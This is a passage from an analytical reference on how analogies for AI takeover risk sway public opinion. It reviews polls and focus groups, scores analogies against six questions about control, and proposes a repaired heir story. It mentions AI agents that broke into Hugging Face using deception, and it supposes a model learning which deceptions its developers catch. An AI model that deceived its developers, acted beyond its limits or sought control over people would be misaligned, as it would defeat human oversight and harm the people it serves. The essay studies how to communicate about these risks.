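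The result held up in a second study of 604 people nine months later. That study also found that people who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. So the way a speaker presents AI can affect what people believe about it and how carefully they use it. But Chen and colleagues asked mainly about the models' minds and people's trust in them. They didn't ask what humanity could gain or lose, or who would be in charge.

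Human-like language had little effect in one study, while the companion video clearly had an effect in the other. The studies measured different beliefs, which could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that Hou's team changed only the wording, whereas the companion video gave people several minutes of different content. If so, mentioning gorillas in passing will probably change listeners' beliefs very little, and working through the comparison for five minutes may change them more.

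### Arguments about extinction

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in 2024. Each person estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate.

In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is tiny compared with the average starting estimate of 24% and smaller than the differences that came from how people entered their answers. People gave much lower estimates when they chose a range by pressing a button, possibly because some of the buttons offered very low ranges.

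Counterarguments had a bigger effect. In the first poll, which listed objections to each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, often after calling the argument fairly compelling, and 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the objections from later polls, estimates rose slightly overall. An analogy that persuades an audience when nobody rebuts it might therefore have the opposite effect in a debate. One reader suggested adding a reply to each objection to see whether the original effect returned.

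The argument that AI would be like a second species did worse than arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people pursuing bad aims or change coming too fast. The argument from expert opinion did worst. Its text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, and the same reader pointed out that many respondents had already given a higher number. Somebody who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has a reason to lower their estimate.

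The ranking is too uncertain to use as a guide. If the 500 people were spread evenly, about 45 read each argument, of whom roughly 9 would have raised their estimate and 7 lowered it. A few people answering differently could have changed the order. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Nobody read the second species argument without its gorilla analogy, so the analogy may not be the reason it did poorly.

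An hour-long public event had a larger effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard and then answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

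The median answer moved up by one range, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer, while the newcomers' answers moved most.

| How much people already knew about the topic | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
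| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although those researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded. There was no comparison group, and 40 people who answered the first survey don't appear in the matched results, perhaps because some left unimpressed. One of the two people reporting the results was also the speaker. The event suggests that people new to the subject can change their minds within an hour. But it tested a talk, a conversation and a question session together, so it can't show whether any analogy in them helped.

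### Jobs, children and extinction

People may accept that a risk exists and still do nothing about it. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and the weakest of four messages each time.

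Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Because this test forces people to choose between messages, it shows how the messages rank but not how strong they are. Someone who finds all four messages alarming still has to call one of them the weakest. Each theme also had only three messages, and the mental health theme scored badly largely because of one, in which AI had been a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. A single message could also have lowered the score for existential risk, so the result is good evidence about those three messages but weaker evidence about other ways of explaining the danger.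 The test compared themes and tactics but did not compare analogies with each other.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They took these explanations from research on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly for AI. An analogy should help with the third problem, because it connects a strange danger to something familiar. Anti-nuclear campaigners had less of this problem, since many people in 1983 still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. For AI takeover, the familiar reference points are mostly films, which Trippenbach's team thinks make a takeover look like the work of a supervillain.

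They therefore recommend talking about jobs and children first, then pressing for safeguards such as independent audits and tests before release, which would also help against catastrophes. That may be the best way to get a law passed, but it doesn't teach anyone how humanity could lose control of its future. People persuaded by concerns about jobs might also be satisfied once someone promised them an income.

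### The break-in at Hugging Face

By the summer of 2026, campaigners could point to a real event. The research company Engagious ran dial tests in focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

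The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face, including the deception involved. Most participants hadn't heard about the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

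An event plausibly persuades people better than an authority does, which is consistent with how poorly expert opinion did in the AI Impacts polls. But the evidence is thin. Engagious doesn't state how many people took part, and it didn't assign them to the two scripts at random. It also made other changes to the script between rounds, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Some of the difference could have come from those changes or from who took part in each round.

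The account of the break-in reminded people of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Star Trek*. Engagious may have encouraged this by acknowledging in its August script that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Still, the list fits Trench and Minervino's finding that people think of comparisons that are similar on the surface. A story about a disobedient machine reminds people of other disobedient machines, and hardly anyone is likely to think of a trustee or an oil state.

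The break-in was a real event involving AI systems, not an analogy. It refutes the claim that AI never acts outside the limits people set for it, but it doesn't show that such systems could hold on to power. A listener who then pictures *The Terminator* adds a war between machines and people that nothing in the incident supports. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a little more apt because it runs the ship that the crew depend on for air. But HAL also kills people, so neither film would help anyone recognise a future in which they live well but make none of the decisions.

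Engagious found that people also didn't believe the opposing messages' most optimistic claims about health, food and the economy, and rejected a comparison of AI with an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, such as safety testing and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wanted only those policies might not need to convince anyone that AI could cause a catastrophe.

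### Effect and truth

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, wanted to move people's attention in the opposite direction. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't aware or conscious as people are. In focus groups and one-to-one interviews, some participants first said that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They seemed reassured when they heard that it isn't conscious, and started to talk about it as something people can control.

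FrameWorks counts this as a success because it wants the public to discuss how biased data can harm poor and minority communities, and it found that fears of an AI takeover hindered that discussion. The subject is a legitimate choice, and the examples from policing and health insurance are serious.

The reassurance came from focus groups with only 36 people in total, held in August 2023. The FrameWorks Institute also ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, but it doesn't report a survey result on fear of takeover. The closest survey result is that people who read about the human work behind AI agreed less with the idea that AI doesn't need humans. Their scores were about 4% or 6% lower, depending on the version they read, than those of people who had read nothing.

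The description would have calmed people whether or not they had anything to fear, so the calm in the focus groups shows that it was reassuring but isn't evidence that the risk is zero. The same applies to alarming messages. Soares's audience left with a median estimate of 70%, which isn't evidence that the true figure is 70%.

The description also encourages faulty reasoning. Present AI systems may well lack consciousness, but the argument that AI could take control doesn't depend on AI being conscious. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without being aware of the board. The relevant questions are whether a system can pursue an aim effectively and whether people can stop it. The FrameWorks Institute treats a disputed question as settled when it calls the idea of an intelligent being that threatens humanity's existence a misconception.

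Some of its wording is also out of date. According to one sample message, AI's output has no practical effect until people interpret and apply it. That was a fair description of the scoring systems FrameWorks mainly had in mind, but not of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which acted on their output themselves.

### The experiment that is missing

The FrameWorks Institute ran randomised tests of metaphors for bias in AI, not for the stakes of advanced AI. One text compared AI's results to an echo of society's biases. It increased agreement that biased AI causes harm by only 1.75% compared with no message, which could have been chance. A second text kept the echo but added that the powerful have a lot of control and everyone else has very little, and it increased agreement by 6.5%. Since both texts used the echo, the statement about power probably caused most of that increase. People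 who read another text, which said that AI amplifies bias, were about 4% less likely to think of AI as unbiased, but they too were compared only with people who had read nothing.

Searches of research preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned people to different analogies for the stakes of advanced AI, such as the bomb, the orphan with a company and the gorillas. Such an experiment may have been published elsewhere. Until it is found, claims that one of these analogies works better on the public than another are guesses, even when experienced people make them.

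The experiment wouldn't be difficult. One group would read a plain statement that people might lose control of their future to AI. Each of the other groups would read the same statement with a different analogy added, and the analogies would be about the same length. The control group would also read neutral text of that length, so that differences between it and the other groups couldn't be due to the length of the message.

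The questions would matter as much as the analogies. Most existing surveys measure how likely people think a catastrophe is or how worried they are, and an analogy could raise both numbers while giving a false picture of what would happen. Researchers would learn more by describing a future in which everyone is rich and healthy but AI makes every important decision, and asking whether the people in it have lost anything. People who had read the orphan analogy might say yes more often than those who had read the bomb analogy. Separate questions could then cover how much people stand to lose, how likely that loss is and who would be making the decisions.

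A test comparing a plain statement with four analogies would need many more participants than most of these studies had. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% of people giving a particular answer, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group. The five groups would need 8,000 in total, slightly more than took part in FrameWorks' three survey experiments combined. Researchers should also ask the same people again a month later, because an analogy whose effect fades within minutes won't help anyone decide how to vote.

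## What makes an analogy accurate about control over the future

An experiment on audiences could show which analogy people respond to best, but not which is accurate. Matthew Barnett's *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) argues that people rely on analogies for AI risk far too much and should use detailed arguments instead. In one of its ten examples, the interviewer Rob Wiblin compares predicting advanced AI to predicting how octopuses will behave when only their sea-snail ancestors exist. In another, the journalist Ezra Klein compares programmers to people casting spells with no idea what will come through the portal.

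Barnett thinks such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work, yet leave listeners feeling that they have a model of those systems. Someone with a model of a car engine can predict what happens when the oil runs out. Klein's portal gives no basis for predictions about AI, such as whether more testing would make it safer, but a listener may still come away believing that AI is sinister and beyond anyone's control.

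### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Barnett also complains that people choose an analogy for the image it evokes. In her 2023 interview, Ajeya Cotra repeated an art podcast's comparison to people raising a lion cub or baby chimpanzee that may be charming when young but could tear off their faces as an adult. Barnett asks why she picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been "equally valid". He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that misalignment is possible, but sees no reason to think it a better guide than the retriever to whether misalignment is likely.

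Lawyers have the same problem. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, describes a copyright dispute over image generators. People suing the makers called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Critics replied that the generators store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A collage of copied pictures may well infringe copyright, while measuring a painting generally doesn't, so each side had picked a comparison that assumed its conclusion.

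When someone argues that a claim true of one case is also true of a second, similar case, the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton asks whether some third case is also similar but points to a different conclusion. The retriever is such a case. The comparison with the chimpanzee may still hold, but the speaker has to explain why the chimpanzee is more like AI than the retriever is.

Neither the retriever nor the ape is clearly the closer analogy for AI. Breeders selected retrievers for their temperament over many generations, which resembles training an AI model more than taking an ape from the wild does. But the retriever is a rare success, since people have domesticated only a few dozen of the world's more than 6,000 mammal species. Neither animal grows up to be more intelligent than its owner, which matters more for control than any difference between the two comparisons.

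In a comment on Barnett's post, Chris Leong said he thought giving up analogies would be a losing strategy because most people need something concrete. He suggested offering two at a time and explaining which is better, or where AI lies between them. He noted that the interview had done something like this, since Wiblin and Cotra also discussed people who see AI as a tool like Google Maps. Barnett answered that well-informed optimists don't think of AI that way. Pairing analogies therefore helps only if the speaker includes the one the other side would choose.

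An analogy is easier to defend when the speaker gives a reason for choosing it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for comparing AI training to evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that AI's eventual aims will be as hard to predict. The critics, who run a company that wants to automate work, answer that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing it learns during its life. Training adjusts every number in a model directly. They think training is closer to how a brain learns, and that upbringing largely determines what people become. They say someone who grows up where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will reliably come to agree.

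The point about genes is a good reason to prefer their comparison, but their example is less convincing. The medieval Church condemned lending at interest for centuries, and Italian bankers who had grown up with that teaching still collected interest by disguising it as a charge for exchanging currency. They had learned which loans would get them into trouble, much as a model might learn which kinds of deception its developers catch.

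### Forecasts also rest on comparisons

Barnett called his own picture of the future deliberately evocative and not an argument. He expected AI systems to be "born directly into our society" to fill "human-shaped holes" in it. They would learn from human writing, share many of our concepts, and work with people everywhere. Hundreds of millions of people would have them as friends. Developers would inspect and select them, progress would probably be gradual, and regulation would increase dramatically.

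Some of this picture has held up well, since many millions of people now talk to AI every day. It is harder to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were products of this same process of inspection and selection. It also leaves largely open who would be in charge. If AI takes over enough of the roles that people now fill, including those of ministers and generals, people could be on friendly terms with it and still have very little left to decide.

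David Manheim, who had asked people to stop using biorisk as shorthand for AI risk, gave one of the best replies to Barnett. The AI systems in dispute don't exist yet, so Barnett has to infer what they will be like from something else. Barnett called his view a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", which makes today's chatbots the source of an analogy and future AI the target. Manheim called this kind of reasoning "analogy with extra steps". He thought an open analogy was better in one respect, because everyone can see what the argument is.

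People can also start from today's models and reach a different forecast. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* combines a very favourable view of current models with serious worry that later problems will be harder to detect. Even this careful forecast uses an analogy to describe the difficulty. On a scale borrowed from the researcher Chris Olah, alignment would be about as hard as inventing the steam engine if developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they could easily detect.

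Barnett's remaining objection is narrower, and he states it in a footnote. He accepts analogies that explain a concept or show how someone pictures a thing, as long as nobody treats them as arguments. An analogy can support a forecast only as one example from a whole class, and the forecaster must search for every relevant example, including the unhelpful ones. Anyone who uses Cortés to estimate how often small forces conquer large states must also count Narváez, whose expedition to Florida ended in disaster. Manheim's reply is consistent with this. An analogy may illustrate a claim or show that something is possible, but anything beyond that requires evidence about AI.

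### Six questions

An illustration can still give a false picture of who would be in charge, so it needs checking too. Many philosophers think people can only judge arguments from analogy case by case. Meinertsen's *A Method for Evaluation of Arguments from Analogy* instead proposes a general method based on the argument's form and four core questions. The six questions below are this reference's own and test only whether a comparison gives an accurate picture of control over the future.

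An accurate analogy distinguishes who decides from who benefits. In 2008 a Los Angeles court put Britney Spears under a conservatorship, an arrangement for people who can't manage their own affairs. Her father controlled her money for most of the next 13 years and her personal life for much of that time. She earned millions of dollars from a long-running show in Las Vegas but couldn't choose her own lawyer until 2021, so her income alone would not have revealed how little control she had.

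A good analogy shows whether people who have lost control could still use their right to take it back. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's government make laws without it for four years. The time limit did not work as a safeguard, because by 1937 the government had banned every other party, and only Nazis and their invited guests sat in the parliament that renewed the law.

*Does the comparison assume an outside enforcer?* Barnett and colleagues observe that nobody could easily switch off Microsoft, yet Microsoft couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice and correct problems. But much of what restrains Microsoft is outside the company. In 2001 a US appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, and the company later accepted limits on its business practices. If Microsoft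 had also run the courts and the police, the comparison would be much less reassuring.

An accurate analogy shows that people make and shape the AI. In Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message", humanity plays the part of the AI, living inside a simulation with what amounts to thousands of years to outwit the slower beings outside. A reader of *That Alien Message the Animation* objected that the humans in the story have a whole universe's computing power, while an AI has only what people give it, at least until it seizes more. The story hides this important advantage. One of the Americans surveyed by Cheng and colleagues avoided the mistake by comparing humanity to a mother whose child grows up to be president.

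An accurate analogy allows for several parties, including people who use AI to rule others. An analogy in which all of humanity faces AI leaves these people out. Mir Jafar, a general in Bengal, was in a comparable position. In 1757 he secretly agreed to help the British East India Company defeat his own ruler, and the Company put him on the throne. He ruled millions of people with the help of a power he couldn't control, and three years later the Company replaced him with his son-in-law.

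An accurate analogy conveys how much is at stake without implying how likely the loss is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to young dragons that people try to enslave. Once grown, the dragons all nod to one another and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. The parable also implies that the loss is certain, because every dragon turns on its owner. A comparison to home insurance avoids this, because people insure against losing a whole house without expecting a fire.

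These questions are also a selection, one that gives priority to control. A reader who cared only about whether people will be healthy and happy would ask different ones. But the questions don't assume that AI will be hostile, and they reveal flaws in reassuring comparisons as well as frightening ones. The golden retriever analogy shows that people shape the animal, but it fails the last question because it makes a good outcome seem almost certain.

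### Seven families of comparison

The verdicts in the table are also this reference's own. "Yes" means the comparison fits the question well. "Partly" often means that one analogy in the family does and another doesn't. For instance, a tiger cub's owner raises it, but gorillas had no part in designing humans.

| Comparison | Separates deciding from benefiting | Shows whether people can regain control | Works without an outside enforcer | Shows people shaping the AI | Allows for several parties | Conveys size without likelihood |
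|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and pandemics | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity, steam and horses | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| The eight-year-old heir | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Owning galaxies | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Oil states | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gorillas, tiger cubs and babies | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
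| Geniuses, aliens and conquistadors | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

Counting the yeses would be misleading. The oil state analogy has the most, but its one "No" marks a serious omission, since oil has no aims for anyone to shape. An analogy can also be useful without a yes to every question. Someone who only wants to explain why rivals find it hard to stop can use the nuclear weapons analogy, as long as the listener doesn't take it further.

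One could dispute the "Yes" for nuclear weapons under likelihood, because nuclear war frightens people and fear can make an event seem probable. But the comparison can lead people to different estimates. One listener may think of eight decades without a nuclear war, while another may remember the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen.

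The comparison to owning galaxies gets a "No" under deciding because it doesn't distinguish between an owner who is free to use her title and one whose title is in a register kept by an AI that nobody can overrule. People who like the idea of owning galaxies will object that owners do decide, since an owner may do as she likes with her own stars, but this is true only while her title holds.

The heir analogy's "Partly" for outside enforcement is the most borderline rating. Nobody steps in to help the child in Cotra's story, which counts in the analogy's favour. But a company exists only because the law recognises it, and readers know that real courts protect children who have money, so many will imagine a judge whom Cotra never mentions.

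### Repairing the heir analogy

In Cotra's story, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell honest applicants from crooks. The table suggests what to change in this story, and the revision that follows is this reference's own.

The ending is the easiest thing to change. Cotra's child may well end up penniless. If the manager instead keeps him in luxury for life, the listener has to notice that he has lost something other than money. This change adds only a few words, but it makes the story less alarming, and some people will think the child has done well.

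Removing the imaginary judge from the analogy takes more work. The child could inherit part of a remote island with no government except the heirs, so that whoever runs the island also controls its guards and its court. Inheriting an island is less familiar to listeners than a company, though, and they will also wonder why there are no adults.

For the analogy to show that people shape AI, the child has to train apprentices instead of hiring adults who are already trained. The apprentices start out knowing nothing, and he rewards whatever work looks good to him. They learn much faster than he does, so he can't count on catching up when he is older. This change corrects two faults in the analogy, but no real apprentice overtakes his teacher in everything within weeks, so listeners can no longer draw on what they know about employees.

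A single child could also refuse to train anyone. With several heirs on the island, a child who holds back may fall behind the others, and one of them may use her apprentices to seize a neighbour's land. The listener then has to follow two conflicts at once, one among the children and one between the children and the apprentices.

Finally, the crowd of crooks has to go, because it makes betrayal seem likely. If nobody knows what any apprentice wants, the story no longer suggests a probability. It also no longer has a villain, and it loses the saints, sycophants and schemers, which are probably what people remember best. With all five changes, the story runs as follows:

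> Several eight-year-olds each inherit part of a remote island with no government but their own. They can't run their land, so they train apprentices who start out knowing nothing but learn far faster than the children. The children reward whatever work looks good to them, and nobody can tell what any apprentice really wants. A child who waits falls behind the others, and one may use her apprentices to take over her neighbours' land. If the apprentices come to run the farms, the guards and the court, the children may live in luxury for life, but they can change a decision only if the apprentices let them.

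That version takes 107 words, nearly five times as many as the one-sentence version. It does better, though not perfectly, on the four questions that the original failed or only partly passed. People know many stories about disloyal servants, so they may still expect a bad ending.

The apprentices are also human. Cotra reports that some optimists find her types of applicant too anthropomorphic, and changing how the apprentices grow up doesn't answer that objection. Replacing them with machines might, but the story would then be about AI itself instead of an analogy for it.

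### Saying it without an analogy

A plain statement can cover the same ground:

> People are building AI systems that may become better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. If people let those systems run the economy, the government and the army, they may be unable to take back control, even if everyone becomes rich. A few people might also use AI to rule everyone else. Nobody knows how likely either outcome is.

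This statement covers all six questions in 61 words, and the listener doesn't have to work out what children and apprentices stand for. Unlike the story, it doesn't explain why people might trust the wrong system. It would help to add that developers can test how a system behaves but can't yet reliably tell what it would do with more power. Even with that extra sentence, the statement is shorter than the repaired story.

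The word "run" is also a metaphor, since it describes what managers do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that phrases like "AI thinks" and "alien intelligence" can mislead even scientists. It suggests saying that a system's output contains an answer, rather than that the system knows the answer. Similarly, one could say that officials carry out whatever the system's output recommends. This wording is more exact as long as officials still carry out the recommendations, and it makes clear that they could refuse. "Run" is more accurate for agents that act through computers with nobody in between.

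The plain statement's main weakness is that people may forget it by the next day, while a child with a trillion dollars is easy to remember. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI, but a speaker can use both a plain statement and an analogy. In Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes the difficulties of alignment in plain words. He also compares preparing for AI systems far more capable than people to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials, and says this "barely feels like an analogy".

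The repaired story has a similar problem. Each change makes it more like AI but less like anything the listener already knows, and the reason for using an analogy was to start from something familiar. A speaker with two minutes would probably do better to give the plain statement, then use Cotra's original child for the point he illustrates best, that someone can own everything and still be unable to check what his manager tells him. If a listener asks what happens when the child grows up, the speaker can say that the comparison fails there, because people can't expect to catch up with AI just by waiting.
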